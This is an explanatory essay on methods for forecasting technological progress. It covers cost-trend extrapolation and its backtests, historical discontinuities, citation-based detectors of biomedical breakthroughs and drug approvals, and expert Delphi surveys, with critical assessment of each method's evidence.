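For solar modules, s is about 0.15. With that value and m = 20, the variance five years ahead is 0.0225 × (5 + 1.25), or 0.14, and the standard deviation is 0.375. Since y is a logarithm, one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of exp(0.375), or about 1.5. The actual cost should therefore lie between the forecast divided by 1.5 and the forecast multiplied by 1.5 roughly two times in three. Twenty years ahead, the variance is 0.0225 × (20 + 20), or 0.9, and the factor is 2.6.

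Real shocks tend to persist, so a year of unusually fast decline often precedes another. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by letting each year's change include a fraction θ of the previous year's shock. With θ = 0.63, which best matched the errors they observed, the variance of long-range forecast errors nearly doubles. The table shows the typical error factor for s = 0.15, treating s as known.

| Years ahead | 20 years of data | 20 years of data, persistent shocks | 5 years of data |
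|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 4.5 |

When a falling cost trend is extended further ahead, the future cost becomes less certain, but it becomes more likely to be below today's. With a drift of −0.10, 20 years of data and persistent shocks, the chance that a technology will be no cheaper than today is about 15% after five years and 6% after twenty. Farmer and Lafond used 33 years of solar prices to estimate a chance of about 5% that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

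Technologies that improve faster are also harder to predict. Among those Farmer and Lafond studied, s rose almost in step with the rate of improvement. It was 0.02 for milk, whose cost fell by 2% a year, 0.24 for transistors and 0.83 for DNA sequencing. With s at 0.83 and 20 years of data, the typical error after five years is a factor of eight. The DNA sequencing trend would cut the cost 67-fold in that time, so the forecast would still be informative, but a budget based on its central figure could be badly wrong.

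### The backtests

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data each. They placed themselves at each past date in turn, fitted every formula to the earlier data alone and compared its forecasts with the later costs. The candidates were:

- Moore's law
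- Wright's law
- Wright's law with a one-year lag
- a rule in which cost depends only on annual output, which represents economies of scale
- a combination of cumulative and annual output
- a combination of cumulative output and time, proposed by the economist William Nordhaus

Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Nordhaus's formula fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that the team dropped it from the final comparison. This is typical of overfitting, in which a flexible formula fits chance patterns that do not recur. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

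Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from six years of data. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts when it includes persistent shocks. Without those shocks, the predicted squared errors were about half as large as the actual ones. They found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, but beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

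These results are strong evidence that cost trends usually continue, but they make forecasting look somewhat easier than it was. Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies using each full series, so they knew which ones had ended up improving, which is a mild form of leakage. They dropped 13 others, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to leave it out. They also chose θ to fit the same forecast errors they used to test the model, whereas estimates from the individual technologies averaged only about 0.25. Fitting one parameter to more than 6,000 forecasts leaves little room for overfitting, but the match is not a fully independent test.

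Lafond and colleagues then tested Wright's law on 51 technologies using the actual future production figures, which no real forecaster has. It still predicted costs only slightly better than Moore's law. Cumulative output is a running total, which smooths out good and bad years, so in most industries it grows at an almost steady rate and adds little to knowing how much time has passed. A forecaster who also has to guess future production would lose some or all of that small advantage. An earlier study by Stephan Alberth, using a different method and different data, had found Wright's law far superior.

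The three backtests share an author, J. Doyne Farmer, and draw mostly on one database, so they are not independent confirmations. Researchers assembled the database from whatever cost series they could find. Many of these came from publications about experience curves, where researchers had reason to pick technologies that followed one. Chemicals from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group make up a large part of the data. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of this work at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking, so it is a guide to one group's methods rather than an outside assessment of them.

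### Experts against the curves

Much technology planning relies instead on specialists' estimates. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested both approaches on six energy technologies. It took forecasts from expert surveys and generated others from various past years using Moore's and Wright's laws, then compared both sets with the costs observed in 2019.

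The models' middle estimates were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and the models' ranges included the actual costs more often. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, which is a bad sign given that the experts' earlier ranges had missed more often. Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that forecasts of nuclear power's cost in the United States were also wrong, too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

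Every method in the 2021 comparison underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. This is the opposite of the long-range bias that Farmer and Lafond found, so neither result justifies always correcting forecasts in the same direction. The comparison also provides few independent tests, because it covers six technologies from one sector and judges the forecasts against a single year. A policy or supply glut that made several of these technologies cheaper by 2019 would make all the earlier forecasts for them look too pessimistic.

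The comparison also covered only technologies with cost data, where models have the advantage. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, notes that experts are often the only source for emerging technologies because nobody has yet collected the data. The results favour curves over experts for technologies with a cost record, but don't show which is better for those without one.

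### What a trend leaves out

A lack of past measurements seriously limits the use of trends to forecast breakthroughs. Between about the tenth century and 1945, the power of explosives per unit of weight rose from half that of TNT to twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. There was no series for nuclear explosives to extend, and extending the series for chemical explosives would not have predicted the jump.

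A trend also doesn't show what level it must reach to produce a breakthrough. Before 1919, ships were the fastest way to cross the Atlantic, and their speed had risen gradually for about 80 years. That year John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a modified bomber at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that aeroplanes had been getting faster for years but could not enter the transatlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. A forecaster could have anticipated the change by tracking the range of aeroplanes against the width of the ocean, but not by extending the trend in ship speeds. METR's time-horizon trend for AI has the same limitation, since it does not show how long a horizon an AI system would need for any particular job.

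Sometimes physics sets the threshold. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can cross the Atlantic only if it reaches roughly 7,000 knots, far above the speed of any aircraft in the 1950s. Anyone who saw rockets improving faster than aircraft could have predicted that delivery speeds would jump as soon as rockets had the range.

### How often trends have broken

Grace's article reports a study by AI Impacts of sudden jumps in technological progress. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines the size of a jump as the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years that actually passed. For example, if a measure had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago and is now 800, it made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump counts as 95 years. The researchers called jumps of at least 10 years moderate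 and those of at least 100 years large. They called a jump robust if one of them judged that it clearly departed from an established trend.

AI Impacts (2015) found ten events that caused large, robust jumps in the measures it studied, including the first transatlantic telegraph, the first nuclear weapons and a superconductor discovered in 1987. According to its results page, last updated in 2021, 12 of the 38 measures (32%) had at least one such jump. On average, each measure had about one per thousand years, which would imply a 1% chance in any given decade.

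The researchers searched for jumps, partly by offering a bounty for examples, so they describe their result as a loose upper bound for similar trends. But some of their series cover centuries or millennia in which little changed, and averaging over those years could make the rate too low for modern technology. *A prior for technological discontinuities* tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Its author judged that 12 had shown a big jump, and guessed that about 4 would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. Among technologies that had a jump, it came an average of 88 years after 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. Dividing the 4-in-50 share by 88 years gives a rate of about 0.1% a year for large, robust jumps, the same as AI Impacts' figure.

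The agreement is weaker than it looks. The Wikipedia check relied mainly on encyclopedia entries and personal judgement, and its author acknowledged that an interest in jumps might lead to false positives. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the group had already studied eight of the 50 technologies and confirmed jumps in three.

The definition also makes jumps rare in fast-moving fields. A ten-year jump is a 22% gain for something that improves by 2% a year, but a gain of about 1,000-fold for something that doubles every year. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, or in image recognition with the well-known advance of the neural network AlexNet in 2012. Grace mentions that one chess result was four years ahead of the trend. In a field that doubles every year, a four-year jump is a 16-fold gain, which the study would not count but most funders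 would want to know about.

Jumps often mark the start of faster progress. Grace counted 15 measures whose rate of progress had changed sharply, and in 14 of them a sharp change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin per year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 kelvin per year afterwards. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, forecasters should not expect progress to return to its old rate after a jump.

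### Choosing the metric, the window and the curve

Two people can extend the same history and reach very different forecasts, because the method leaves them several choices.

A narrow metric is more likely to jump than a broad one. In AI Impacts' data, measures of a single product feature, such as the length of a bridge's span, averaged two large jumps each, while the six measures of a product's overall performance had none. Nuclear weapons brought a jump in energy per unit of weight equal to 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate, but no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable brought a 2,085-year jump in the speed of a 140-character message, but a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. A dramatic trend in one feature can therefore mislead a forecaster who wants to predict economic effects.

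Cost is a broader measure, but the product may change. A television set from 1980 is much better than one from 1950, but each counts as one unit. A cost trend may also cover only part of the total cost. Solar modules became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013, but the price of solar electricity also depends on installation, interest rates, sunlight and eventually storage. Farmer and Lafond therefore declined to use their module forecast to predict when solar power would beat coal.

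The fitting window is the stretch of past data that a forecaster uses. A short window makes the estimated drift unreliable. Suppose the true drift is −0.10 and s is 0.15. With five years of data, the estimate will fall between about −0.17 and −0.03 two times in three, which implies a cost-halving time of 4 to 21 years. With 20 years of data, the range narrows to 5–10 years. Farmer and Lafond found that errors kept shrinking as they lengthened the window to 16 years, the longest they could test on a reasonable number of technologies. But a long window makes forecasts worse after a real change of pace. In 1990, a forecast of superconductor temperatures that gave equal weight to every year since 1911 would have used mostly obsolete data. No rule lets a forecaster know immediately whether a few fast years are noise or a new regime. AI Impacts' rule was to wait for a second fast result in a row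 before starting a new trend.

Choosing a curve is hardest when several fit the past equally well. *The real cost of sequencing* describes the long exponential trends in computing as a series of overlapping S-curves, in which each new technology starts slowly, improves rapidly and then levels off. On this account, a forecaster who extends Moore's law is assuming that engineers will keep finding new technologies in time to replace those that level off, while one who fits a single S-curve is assuming that they won't.

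Ship sizes show how much a forecast can depend on the choice of curve. In 1858 the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy warships. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date, fitted their sizes better. On that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early, and the jumps in the warship data disappeared. The same hyperbola implied ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s, but by many measures shipbuilders took about forty years to build anything larger than the *Great Eastern*.

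## Finding breakthroughs early in publications and citations

Most scientific fields have no single quantity, like the price of a solar module, that a forecaster can extrapolate. But every field produces papers that cite earlier work, and analysts use these citations to find topics where scientists are suddenly publishing many new papers that others quickly cite. The resulting forecast identifies a topic that may produce a breakthrough, but it gives only a rough date and doesn't identify which project will succeed.

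### From reference lists to a flagged topic

The analyst first links papers into a network. A direct citation network joins each paper to the papers it cites. A co-citation network joins two papers when later papers cite both of them. Suppose 20 papers cite paper A, 45 cite paper B, and 15 cite both. One common measure of the link's strength is 15 divided by the square root of 20 × 45, or 0.5. Co-citation shows which ideas researchers use together, even if A and B never cite each other. However, a new paper can't enter a co-citation network until other papers have cited it, which delays detection.

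Next, a computer divides the network into topics. NIH's breakthrough detector uses a version of Markov clustering, which calculates where a walker moving at random along the links between papers would end up. The walker tends to stay inside a densely linked group. The algorithm repeatedly raises the probability of likely moves and lowers that of unlikely ones until the network separates into groups. The settings listed in Ecosyste.ms' *predictivebreakthroughs*, a page about the NIH team's code, discard links weaker than 0.35 and fix how finely the algorithm divides the network. Finer divisions produce smaller topics, in which the same number of new papers looks like faster growth. Sixty new papers make up 60% of a topic with 100 papers but only 2% of one with 3,000.

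The analyst then repeats both steps for every past year, using only papers that existed at the time. Otherwise there would be leakage of later information, because today's network groups a 1996 paper according to how people used it over the next thirty years. The computer matches each year's topics to the previous year's by the papers they share, tracing each topic's history, including any splits and mergers.

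For each topic and year, the analyst measures growth (the share of papers that are new), inflow (the share that came from other topics) and influence. NIH measures influence with the relative citation ratio, which adjusts a paper's citations for its age and field so that 1.0 is the average for NIH-funded work. A logistic regression turns these measurements into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b₁ × growth + b₂ × inflow + b₃ × influence))).

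The computer finds the weights a, b₁, b₂ and b₃ that best separate known breakthroughs from other topics. The analyst flags any topic whose score passes a threshold, and the NIH code then filters these candidates.

### The NIH breakthrough signal

*Prediction of transformative breakthroughs in biomedical research* (2025) is the most ambitious use of this method. Davis, Busse and colleagues sorted the 17.2 million papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, into about 50,000 topics and rebuilt the network for each year from 1981 to 2017. Willis, a co-author, says they then picked 21 topics that had won a major prize, such as a Nobel or a Lasker Award, and looked at how each had developed beforehand. In all 21, a burst of papers appeared while the topic was changing fast, and many of those papers quickly became influential.

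Growth was the strongest indicator of a breakthrough topic, according to *Mirror mirror on the wall, what is the fairest funding call?* (Townson, 2026), a summary for the preprint review site preLights. Breakthrough topics also merged with other topics more often than usual. Journal prestige was a much poorer guide. When the researchers ranked topics by the average citation rate of the journals they appeared in, 135 ordinary topics placed above the breakthroughs.

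Davis and colleagues report that the signal appears up to twelve years before the breakthrough. Willis reports an average of five years, and up to thirty years before a major prize.

The team tested the signal on 1994–1997 and on 2014–2017. Published accounts of the result differ. Willis reports 18 flags in 1994–1997, of which 17 led to a breakthrough. Townson spreads the 18 over both periods and counts two that had not won a major award, one of them a known false positive. Willis's dating is more plausible, because the algorithm flags four or five topics a year, which makes 16 to 20 in four years and about twice as many in eight. The success counts are compatible, because 16 topics had won major awards and Willis also counts a 17th as a breakthrough, probably the questionnaires on quality of life with HIV. The 18th, the group of painkillers that includes Vioxx, was the false positive.

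Even the failure is debatable, because Celebrex, a drug from the same flagged topic, is still on sale with a warning about heart risks.

The flags from 2014–2017 are more interesting as forecasts because many of their outcomes were still unknown when the team made them. In an exchange with readers published by the Good Science Project, Willis gives two that look successful. One is a 2016 flag for optical coherence tomography angiography, which uses light to image blood vessels in the eye. Three developers of optical coherence tomography won a Lasker Award in 2023, but they first published that technique in 1991 and the angiography is a later extension of it, so the prize is weak evidence that something new was coming in 2016. The other, from 2015, is for health care by mobile phone. Its use did spread, but in large part because of the pandemic, which no citation pattern in 2015 could have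 anticipated.

### Misses, and who judged the hits

A detector's precision is the share of flagged cases that were real, and its recall is the share of real cases that it flagged. For 1994–1997, precision was 17 out of 18, or 94%. The 95% interval is wide, from 73% to almost 100%, because the detector flagged only 18 cases.

Recall, the share of all breakthroughs that the method catches, is a much bigger gap in the evidence. Willis acknowledges that the method may not catch every breakthrough and that the small number of cases makes it difficult to formally estimate accuracy. The 21 original breakthroughs can't be used to estimate recall, because the team used them to find the signal. If biomedicine produces ten breakthroughs a year, a detector that flags four or five a year must miss at least half of them, even if every flag is right. A proper test would list all the major prizes awarded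 for discoveries made in, say, 1998–2008, and count how many of the prizewinning topics the algorithm had flagged beforehand.

Heinze et al. (2013) traced the papers that cited each of several known breakthroughs and found that the number of citing papers could grow rapidly or gradually, with one peak or several. A detector that looks for bursts would probably miss breakthroughs whose citations grow gradually.

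The way the team judged success also makes the method look better. It found the signal using winners of prizes such as the Nobel and the Lasker, but it accepted a wider range of recognition when checking the flags. It counted sequencing the human genome because of a National Medal of Science, and a less invasive repair for swollen arteries because of an innovation award from the American College of Surgeons. Both are real advances, but specialist awards are much more common than Nobel prizes, and someone who looks for evidence that a large, influential topic from 1995 later mattered will often find some. A more convincing test would mix the 18 flagged topics with 18 unflagged ones that were just as large and heavily cited, and ask specialists who don't know which are which to mark the breakthroughs. The unflagged topics would also provide a baseline. The flags are obviously better than random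 picks from 50,000 topics, but a funder needs to know whether they are better than a list of the fastest-growing topics.

The lead times depend on which event is used to date the breakthrough. For example, the algorithm flagged the topic of leptin from 1996 data, 14 years before the Lasker Award but two years after Friedman's group identified the gene. A funder who acted on the flag could have sped up later obesity research, but not the discovery of the gene.

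### Flagging future drug approvals

Drug approvals are a more objective marker than prizes. Arabi and Hutchins (2026), in *Forecasting novel therapeutic development in biomedical research*, built a detector for topics that would lead to a drug approved by the FDA, the US drug regulator. Both also co-wrote the NIH breakthrough study.

They started with 640 million citations between biomedical papers and rebuilt the topics for each year, using an algorithm that looks for groups of papers that cite each other much more than chance would produce. They then used the FDA's review documents for drugs approved in 2012 and from 2014 to 2017 to identify the pivotal trials, on which the agency based its decisions. They counted a topic as a success if it contained a paper reporting one of these trials.

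They also compared the full citation network with three pruned versions. The model worked best on the version that left out a citation whenever another paper in the same reference list also cited that work. For example, if paper C cites both A and B, and B cites A, this version drops the link from C to A. This removes references that authors include because everyone in the field does, and keeps those that show a new connection.

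Recent growth and a high share of clinical papers both pointed towards a future approval. A high share of original research pointed the other way, because promising topics attracted many reviews and editorials. The final model had an F1 score of 0.84 on samples with equal numbers of successful and other topics. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

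The score is high only when both are high. For 99 approved drugs, Arabi and Hutchins traced each drug's topic back through the years to find its first high score. About 80% of the drugs had one before approval, and more than 65% had one at least eight years before. The most common lead time was ten years. For 29 drugs, they could find the start date of a pivotal phase 2 trial, in which researchers first test whether a drug works in patients. In 86% of these cases, the first high score came before the trial started.

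These are useful lead times, but the test was easier than real forecasting. Arabi and Hutchins describe the 99 drugs as in-sample, meaning that the model had learned from the same set. They also tested ten drugs from outside the sample, and eight had a high score before approval, but they chose these ten because they were blockbusters, which are probably easier to predict than ordinary drugs. Each topic also had a new chance to pass the threshold every year. With a 16% chance of a false alarm each year, and if the years were independent, a topic would have a 75% chance of at least one false alarm in eight years. Real scores change slowly, so the true figure must be lower, but the 80% should still be compared with the share of random topics that ever passed the threshold over the same period. Arabi and Hutchins show that random topics scored much lower on average, which answers part of this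 concern.

The most informative check uses 21 drugs that had promising phase 2 results and then failed in phase 3, the large final trials. Thirteen of them (62%) had a high score, which appeared on average seven years before the failure. Among approved drugs, 81 of 99 (82%) had a high score. Arabi and Hutchins call the difference statistically insignificant and report a p-value of 0.55, but their counts give about 0.08. Either way, a high score is weak evidence about any one drug. It is 1.3 times as likely for a success as for a failure, so it would raise a drug's chance of approval from 50% to only about 57%.

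Arabi and Hutchins conclude that the model detects promising topics, not promising drugs. For example, the cancer drug iniparib failed, but olaparib and niraparib, drugs of the same class for the same use, later succeeded. The most common index terms in a flagged topic usually included the right disease but seldom the right drug. The model does more than pick popular diseases, though, because successful topics scored 0.31 higher on average than topics of similar size about the same disease in the same year.

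### When the real cases are rare

A balanced sample makes a detector look much better than it will be in practice, because it leaves out most of the cases that could cause a false alarm. The table applies a hypothetical detector, which catches 84% of real cases and wrongly flags 16% of the others, to three sets of topics.

| Set of topics | Hits | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
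| 200 topics, 100 of them real cases | 84 | 16 | 84% | 84% | 0.84 |
| 50,000 topics, 500 real cases | 420 | 7,920 | 5% | 84% | 0.095 |
| 50,000 topics, 5 real cases | 4.2 | 7,999 | 0.05% | 84% | 0.001 |

All three rows use the same detector. With five real cases, a funder would have to look through about 8,000 topics to find four of them. For half of its flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one topic in 12,000.

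The last row fits a search for prizewinning breakthroughs better than a search for drugs. The FDA approves roughly 50 new drugs a year, so over a decade several hundred topics might qualify, as in the middle row. Some of the apparent false alarms would also be real successes, because Arabi and Hutchins had labels for only a minority of approved drugs.

Their headline score comes from balanced samples, and they put the results for the full set of topics in a supplement. They also list 43 topics, out of tens of thousands, that scored above 0.75 in each year from 2023 to 2025, keeping only one topic per disease. This selection is far stricter than the invented detector, though the one-per-disease rule means the list understates how many topics passed. Some of the topics are very broad. The largest is about dysbiosis, an imbalance in the body's microbes, and a new drug somewhere in that field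 would be weak evidence that the method works. The list is public and dated, so anyone can score it in the 2030s.

Other common measures hide the same problem. *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research* (Hutchins, Davis and colleagues, 2019) used two years of citations to predict whether a clinical trial or guideline would ever cite a paper. Its system was right 84% of the time, but its F1 was only 0.56. *Deep forecasting of translational impact in medical research* (2022) predicted which papers would appear in patents, guidelines or policy documents.

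In *Deep forecasting of translational impact in medical research*, models using 43.3 million papers reached an AUROC above 0.9, meaning they scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure more than 90% of the time. This measure doesn't depend on how rare successes are. More usefully, titles and abstracts predicted impact much better than citations did, which suggests that detectors based only on citations ignore a lot of available information. Some researchers now ask language models to predict research topics directly.

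### Single papers, late recognition and Nobel picks

Earlier methods searched for individual papers. *Searching for new breakthroughs in science*, by Winnink, Tijssen and van Raan, describes algorithms that identified papers with signs of a breakthrough 24 to 36 months after publication. The researchers compared these papers with a baseline of highly cited papers, a comparison missing from most later work, and concluded that experts still had to check the algorithms' selections. In 2021, researchers introduced DELPHI, a machine-learning system unrelated to the Delphi survey. According to Times Higher Education's *Artificial intelligence tool predicts ‘seminal’ research*, it was better than simpler citation measures at finding important biotechnology papers that had few citations at first. Its developers also named 50 papers from 2018 that they expected to reach the top 5%. This is an easier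 target than a Nobel prize, since one in twenty papers chosen at random would reach it.

All these methods would miss a "sleeping beauty", a paper that scientists ignore for years and then recognise as important. Gregor Mendel's work on inheritance, published in 1866 and neglected until 1900, is the usual example. Glänzel argues in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition* that real cases are rare. But breakthroughs are rare too, so sleeping beauties could be a tiny share of all papers and still a sizeable share of the ones a funder most wants to find.

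Citations also become less reliable after a discovery succeeds, because scientists stop citing the original paper once everyone knows the result. *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science* (Meng, Varol and Barabási, 2023) found that influential discoveries are mentioned without a citation more often than they are cited. This distorts any later check that uses citation counts to decide which early predictions were right, but it matters little for spotting a topic early.

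Measures of disruption compare how often later authors cite a paper alone with how often they cite it together with the work it built on. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) presents a measure designed to handle discoveries that two groups made independently. Physics World's *Have you published a disruptive paper?* (2026) reports that the researchers applied it to 55 million papers published from 1893 to 2019. Because the measure relies on later citations, it is better suited to identifying past breakthroughs than to predicting new ones.

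The best-known public forecasts based on citations are the Citation Laureates, researchers whom the data company Clarivate has named each year since 2002 as likely Nobel winners. Clarivate's analysts start from extremely highly cited papers and choose among their authors. By 2024, more than 70 of the several hundred people named had won a Nobel. In September 2024 Clarivate named David Baker, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for predicting and designing protein structures, and they won the chemistry prize the following month.

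Clarivate's picks have a good record of predicting a committee's choices, and the company deserves credit for publishing the names in advance. But the picks have no deadline, so a name can become a hit at any time and can't become a miss while the person is alive. They also come long after the science. When Clarivate picked Hassabis and Jumper in September 2024, researchers around the world had been using their system, AlphaFold, for three years.

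### Detecting attention that scientists have already given

A topic can't produce a burst of papers until many scientists have noticed it, so a funder may learn from a flag only what specialists already know. NIH's *Case Study Diving Into Predicted Breakthrough Publications* describes predicted breakthroughs as areas "gaining traction through citations". Willis spoke on a panel about this objection at a May 2026 workshop listed in the National Academies' *Understanding and Scoping Future Research on Disruptive Innovation* (2026). The question in the panel's title was whether such metrics were "doomed to be rear-view mirror measures".

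Willis replies that the attention is itself evidence of a breakthrough. Scientists want to take part in major discoveries, so they stake their careers on a new idea by moving to work on it, and the algorithm detects this movement before a prize or a clinical success. This explanation of the signal is reasonable, and the drug study supports it, since most of its signals came before the phase 2 trials.

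But the method doesn't help with Karikó, Willis's example of why funders need such a tool. Karikó and Drew Weissman published their key result on modified mRNA in 2005. The topic that NIH displays as the emergence of mRNA vaccines already included encouraging results from animal studies and human trials. The signal depends on many scientists taking up an idea, and Karikó's difficulty was that few had. The method can help funders respond sooner once scientists recognize an idea, but it can't find the idea while only a few people believe in it.

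A reader of the Good Science Project objected that only fields with plenty of money and staff can produce a sudden flood of papers, so funding the flagged topics may reward fields that are already rich. Willis answered that funders must also protect the wider base of research from which new topics come, since breakthroughs often arise when two fields meet or one splits. This is a good reason to limit how much funding goes to flagged topics, but it doesn't settle whether the flags favor well-funded fields. Researchers could check this by comparing hit rates for well-funded and poorly funded fields.

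The risk of gaming is harder to dismiss. Willis told readers that the mathematics makes it difficult for a group to cast enough "votes" for itself to trigger a flag, and that people should still check the results. Topics usually contain hundreds or thousands of papers from many institutions, so one laboratory citing itself would have little effect.

Even if nobody cheated, thousands of scientists would move into flagged topics, or describe their existing work in the same terms, if NIH announced extra money for them. Growth would then partly reflect the extra funding, and the algorithm would keep flagging topics that NIH had already funded. AI could cause a similar distortion by making papers easier to write. By METR's count, monthly combinatorics preprints nearly doubled between January and July 2026. The breakthrough detector relies most on growth and was tested on data up to 2017, so it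 would need new tests before anyone could trust its flags in a field where AI has changed how fast papers appear.

### A trial with real money

Willis proposes an experiment to test whether the flags are useful. NIH would take all the topics flagged from 2018 to 2023, about 30, and choose half at random to fund for ten years. Each chosen topic would get $20 million a year, which comes to about $300 million a year and $3 billion overall. After five years and again after ten, researchers would compare how many breakthroughs each half had produced, and how quickly.

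Choosing at random which topics get extra money is the right design, because it separates the effect of the money from the topics' existing promise. But the trial is small, and the detector's record makes the results harder to interpret. If 94% of flagged topics lead to breakthroughs anyway, about 14 of the 15 topics without extra money will succeed, and the funded group can hardly do better. The trial could then show only whether money brings breakthroughs sooner. If the true success rate is nearer half, and 7 of the 15 unfunded topics succeed, at least 14 of the 15 funded topics would have to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual test, as 13 would fall just short.

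Willis's design compares funded and unfunded flagged topics, so it can't show whether the algorithm chooses better than NIH's programme managers. Testing that would require a third group of about 15 topics, picked by the managers without seeing the flags and given the same budget. NIH would also need to keep the list of flagged topics private for all ten years, because other funders and scientists who saw it might move into the unfunded topics.

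## Asking experts when a technology will arrive

A burst of citations can mark a topic as promising but doesn't show when a technology will arrive, so planners who need a date usually ask specialists. In an open meeting, a senior or persuasive person can sway the group, and people dislike abandoning an opinion they have stated in public. RAND designed the Delphi survey to avoid both problems. Participants answer anonymously, and the National Research Council explains that a statistical summary, normally the median, represents the group's view.

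### How the rounds work

The best-known early example is RAND's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964). Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 of them, including 35 RAND staff, answered at least one questionnaire. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart, typically with 14 or 15 replies per round.

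In the first round, the science panel listed inventions that seemed urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. Gordon and Helmer merged the suggestions into 49 items. In the second round, each member divided the probability of each item among periods running from 1965 to beyond 2013. Gordon and Helmer found the year by which each person's probabilities reached 50%. They took the median of those years and the quartiles, which mark off the earliest and latest quarters of the answers.

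In the third round, Gordon and Helmer showed the panel the majority view on ten items that already had rough agreement, and let panelists object. They chose 17 of the remaining items to ask about again, reworded some, and invited anyone far from the majority to explain why. The fourth questionnaire gave the majority's dates and the minority's reasons, and asked for new estimates. The table shows the estimates for two items through the process, with the median first and the quartiles in brackets.

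| Item | Second round | Third round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting some hereditary defects by modifying genes | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Widely accepted use of drugs that change personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

The forecast for gene therapy was very accurate. In 2000 a French team reported that it had restored the immune systems of infants with an inherited deficiency by giving their cells a working gene. The median for personality drugs moved 67 years in a few months, and Gordon and Helmer could not tell whether the feedback, the new wording or changes in the panel's membership had caused the shift.

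On questions asked more than once, the typical gap between the quartiles of the experts' answers shrank to five-eighths of its original width. That gap measures only how far the experts' middle guesses differ, though people often read it as the uncertainty about the date. If every expert thought an event might come at any time between 1970 and 2060, and all gave 2000 as their middle guess, the gap would be zero.

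Anonymous feedback seems to help somewhat. In experiments at RAND in 1968, it improved a group's estimates more often than not, while face-to-face discussion more often made them worse (Dalkey, 1969, *The Delphi Method*). But those groups were estimating almanac facts, which some members may have partly remembered, and nobody can remember the date of a future invention.

### Asking for probabilities

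Many later surveys ask for less information than Gordon and Helmer did. In Japan's 2019 survey, according to the education ministry (MEXT), respondents picked one five-year band for each topic, or chose "already realised", "2051 or later", "will not be realised" or "don't know". The form records the same answer from someone who is almost sure of 2031–2035 and someone who thinks it only slightly more likely than the next band.

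Modern elicitation methods ask experts to state their uncertainty. Some give a year and ask for the probability that the technology will arrive by then, as in the survey on quantum computers and encryption. Others give probabilities and ask for years, such as the years by which the expert sees a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arrival. These years are called quantiles, and each can be scored separately. For a quantile q, the penalty is the number of years between the stated year and the event, multiplied by q if the event comes later than stated and by 1 − q if it comes earlier.

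Suppose two experts both give 2035 as the 50% year, and the event happens in 2040. The first gave 2030 and 2050 as the 10% and 90% years, so their penalty is 0.1 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.5. The second gave 2034 and 2036, so their penalty is 0.1 × 6 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.9 × 4 = 6.7. Their penalties would have been equal if the survey had asked only for the 50% year.

In some rounds, Gordon and Helmer also asked for the year by which an event had a 90% chance of happening, and found that it was typically 1.8 times as far ahead as the 50% year. Under the constant yearly rate used for mathematical problems, the ratio is 3.3. An event with an even chance of happening within 20 years would then need 66 years to reach 90%, while the panels allowed about 36. The panels were treating breakthroughs more like construction projects, which may run late but usually get finished.

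### What became of the 1964 forecasts

RAND has published an informal review of the panels' predictions but has not published a score. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020) credits the panels with predicting artificial organs, oral contraception and automatic translation, among other things. Some of this credit is generous. The contraceptive pill was already on sale in the United States in 1964. The automation panel expected automatic translation with correct grammar in the second half of the 1970s, but good machine translation took until the 2010s.

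Other forecasts were clearly wrong. The panels expected a permanent Moon base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984, and a crewed Mars landing and energy from fusion by 2000. Their median date for a machine that could score above 150 on standard IQ tests was 1990.

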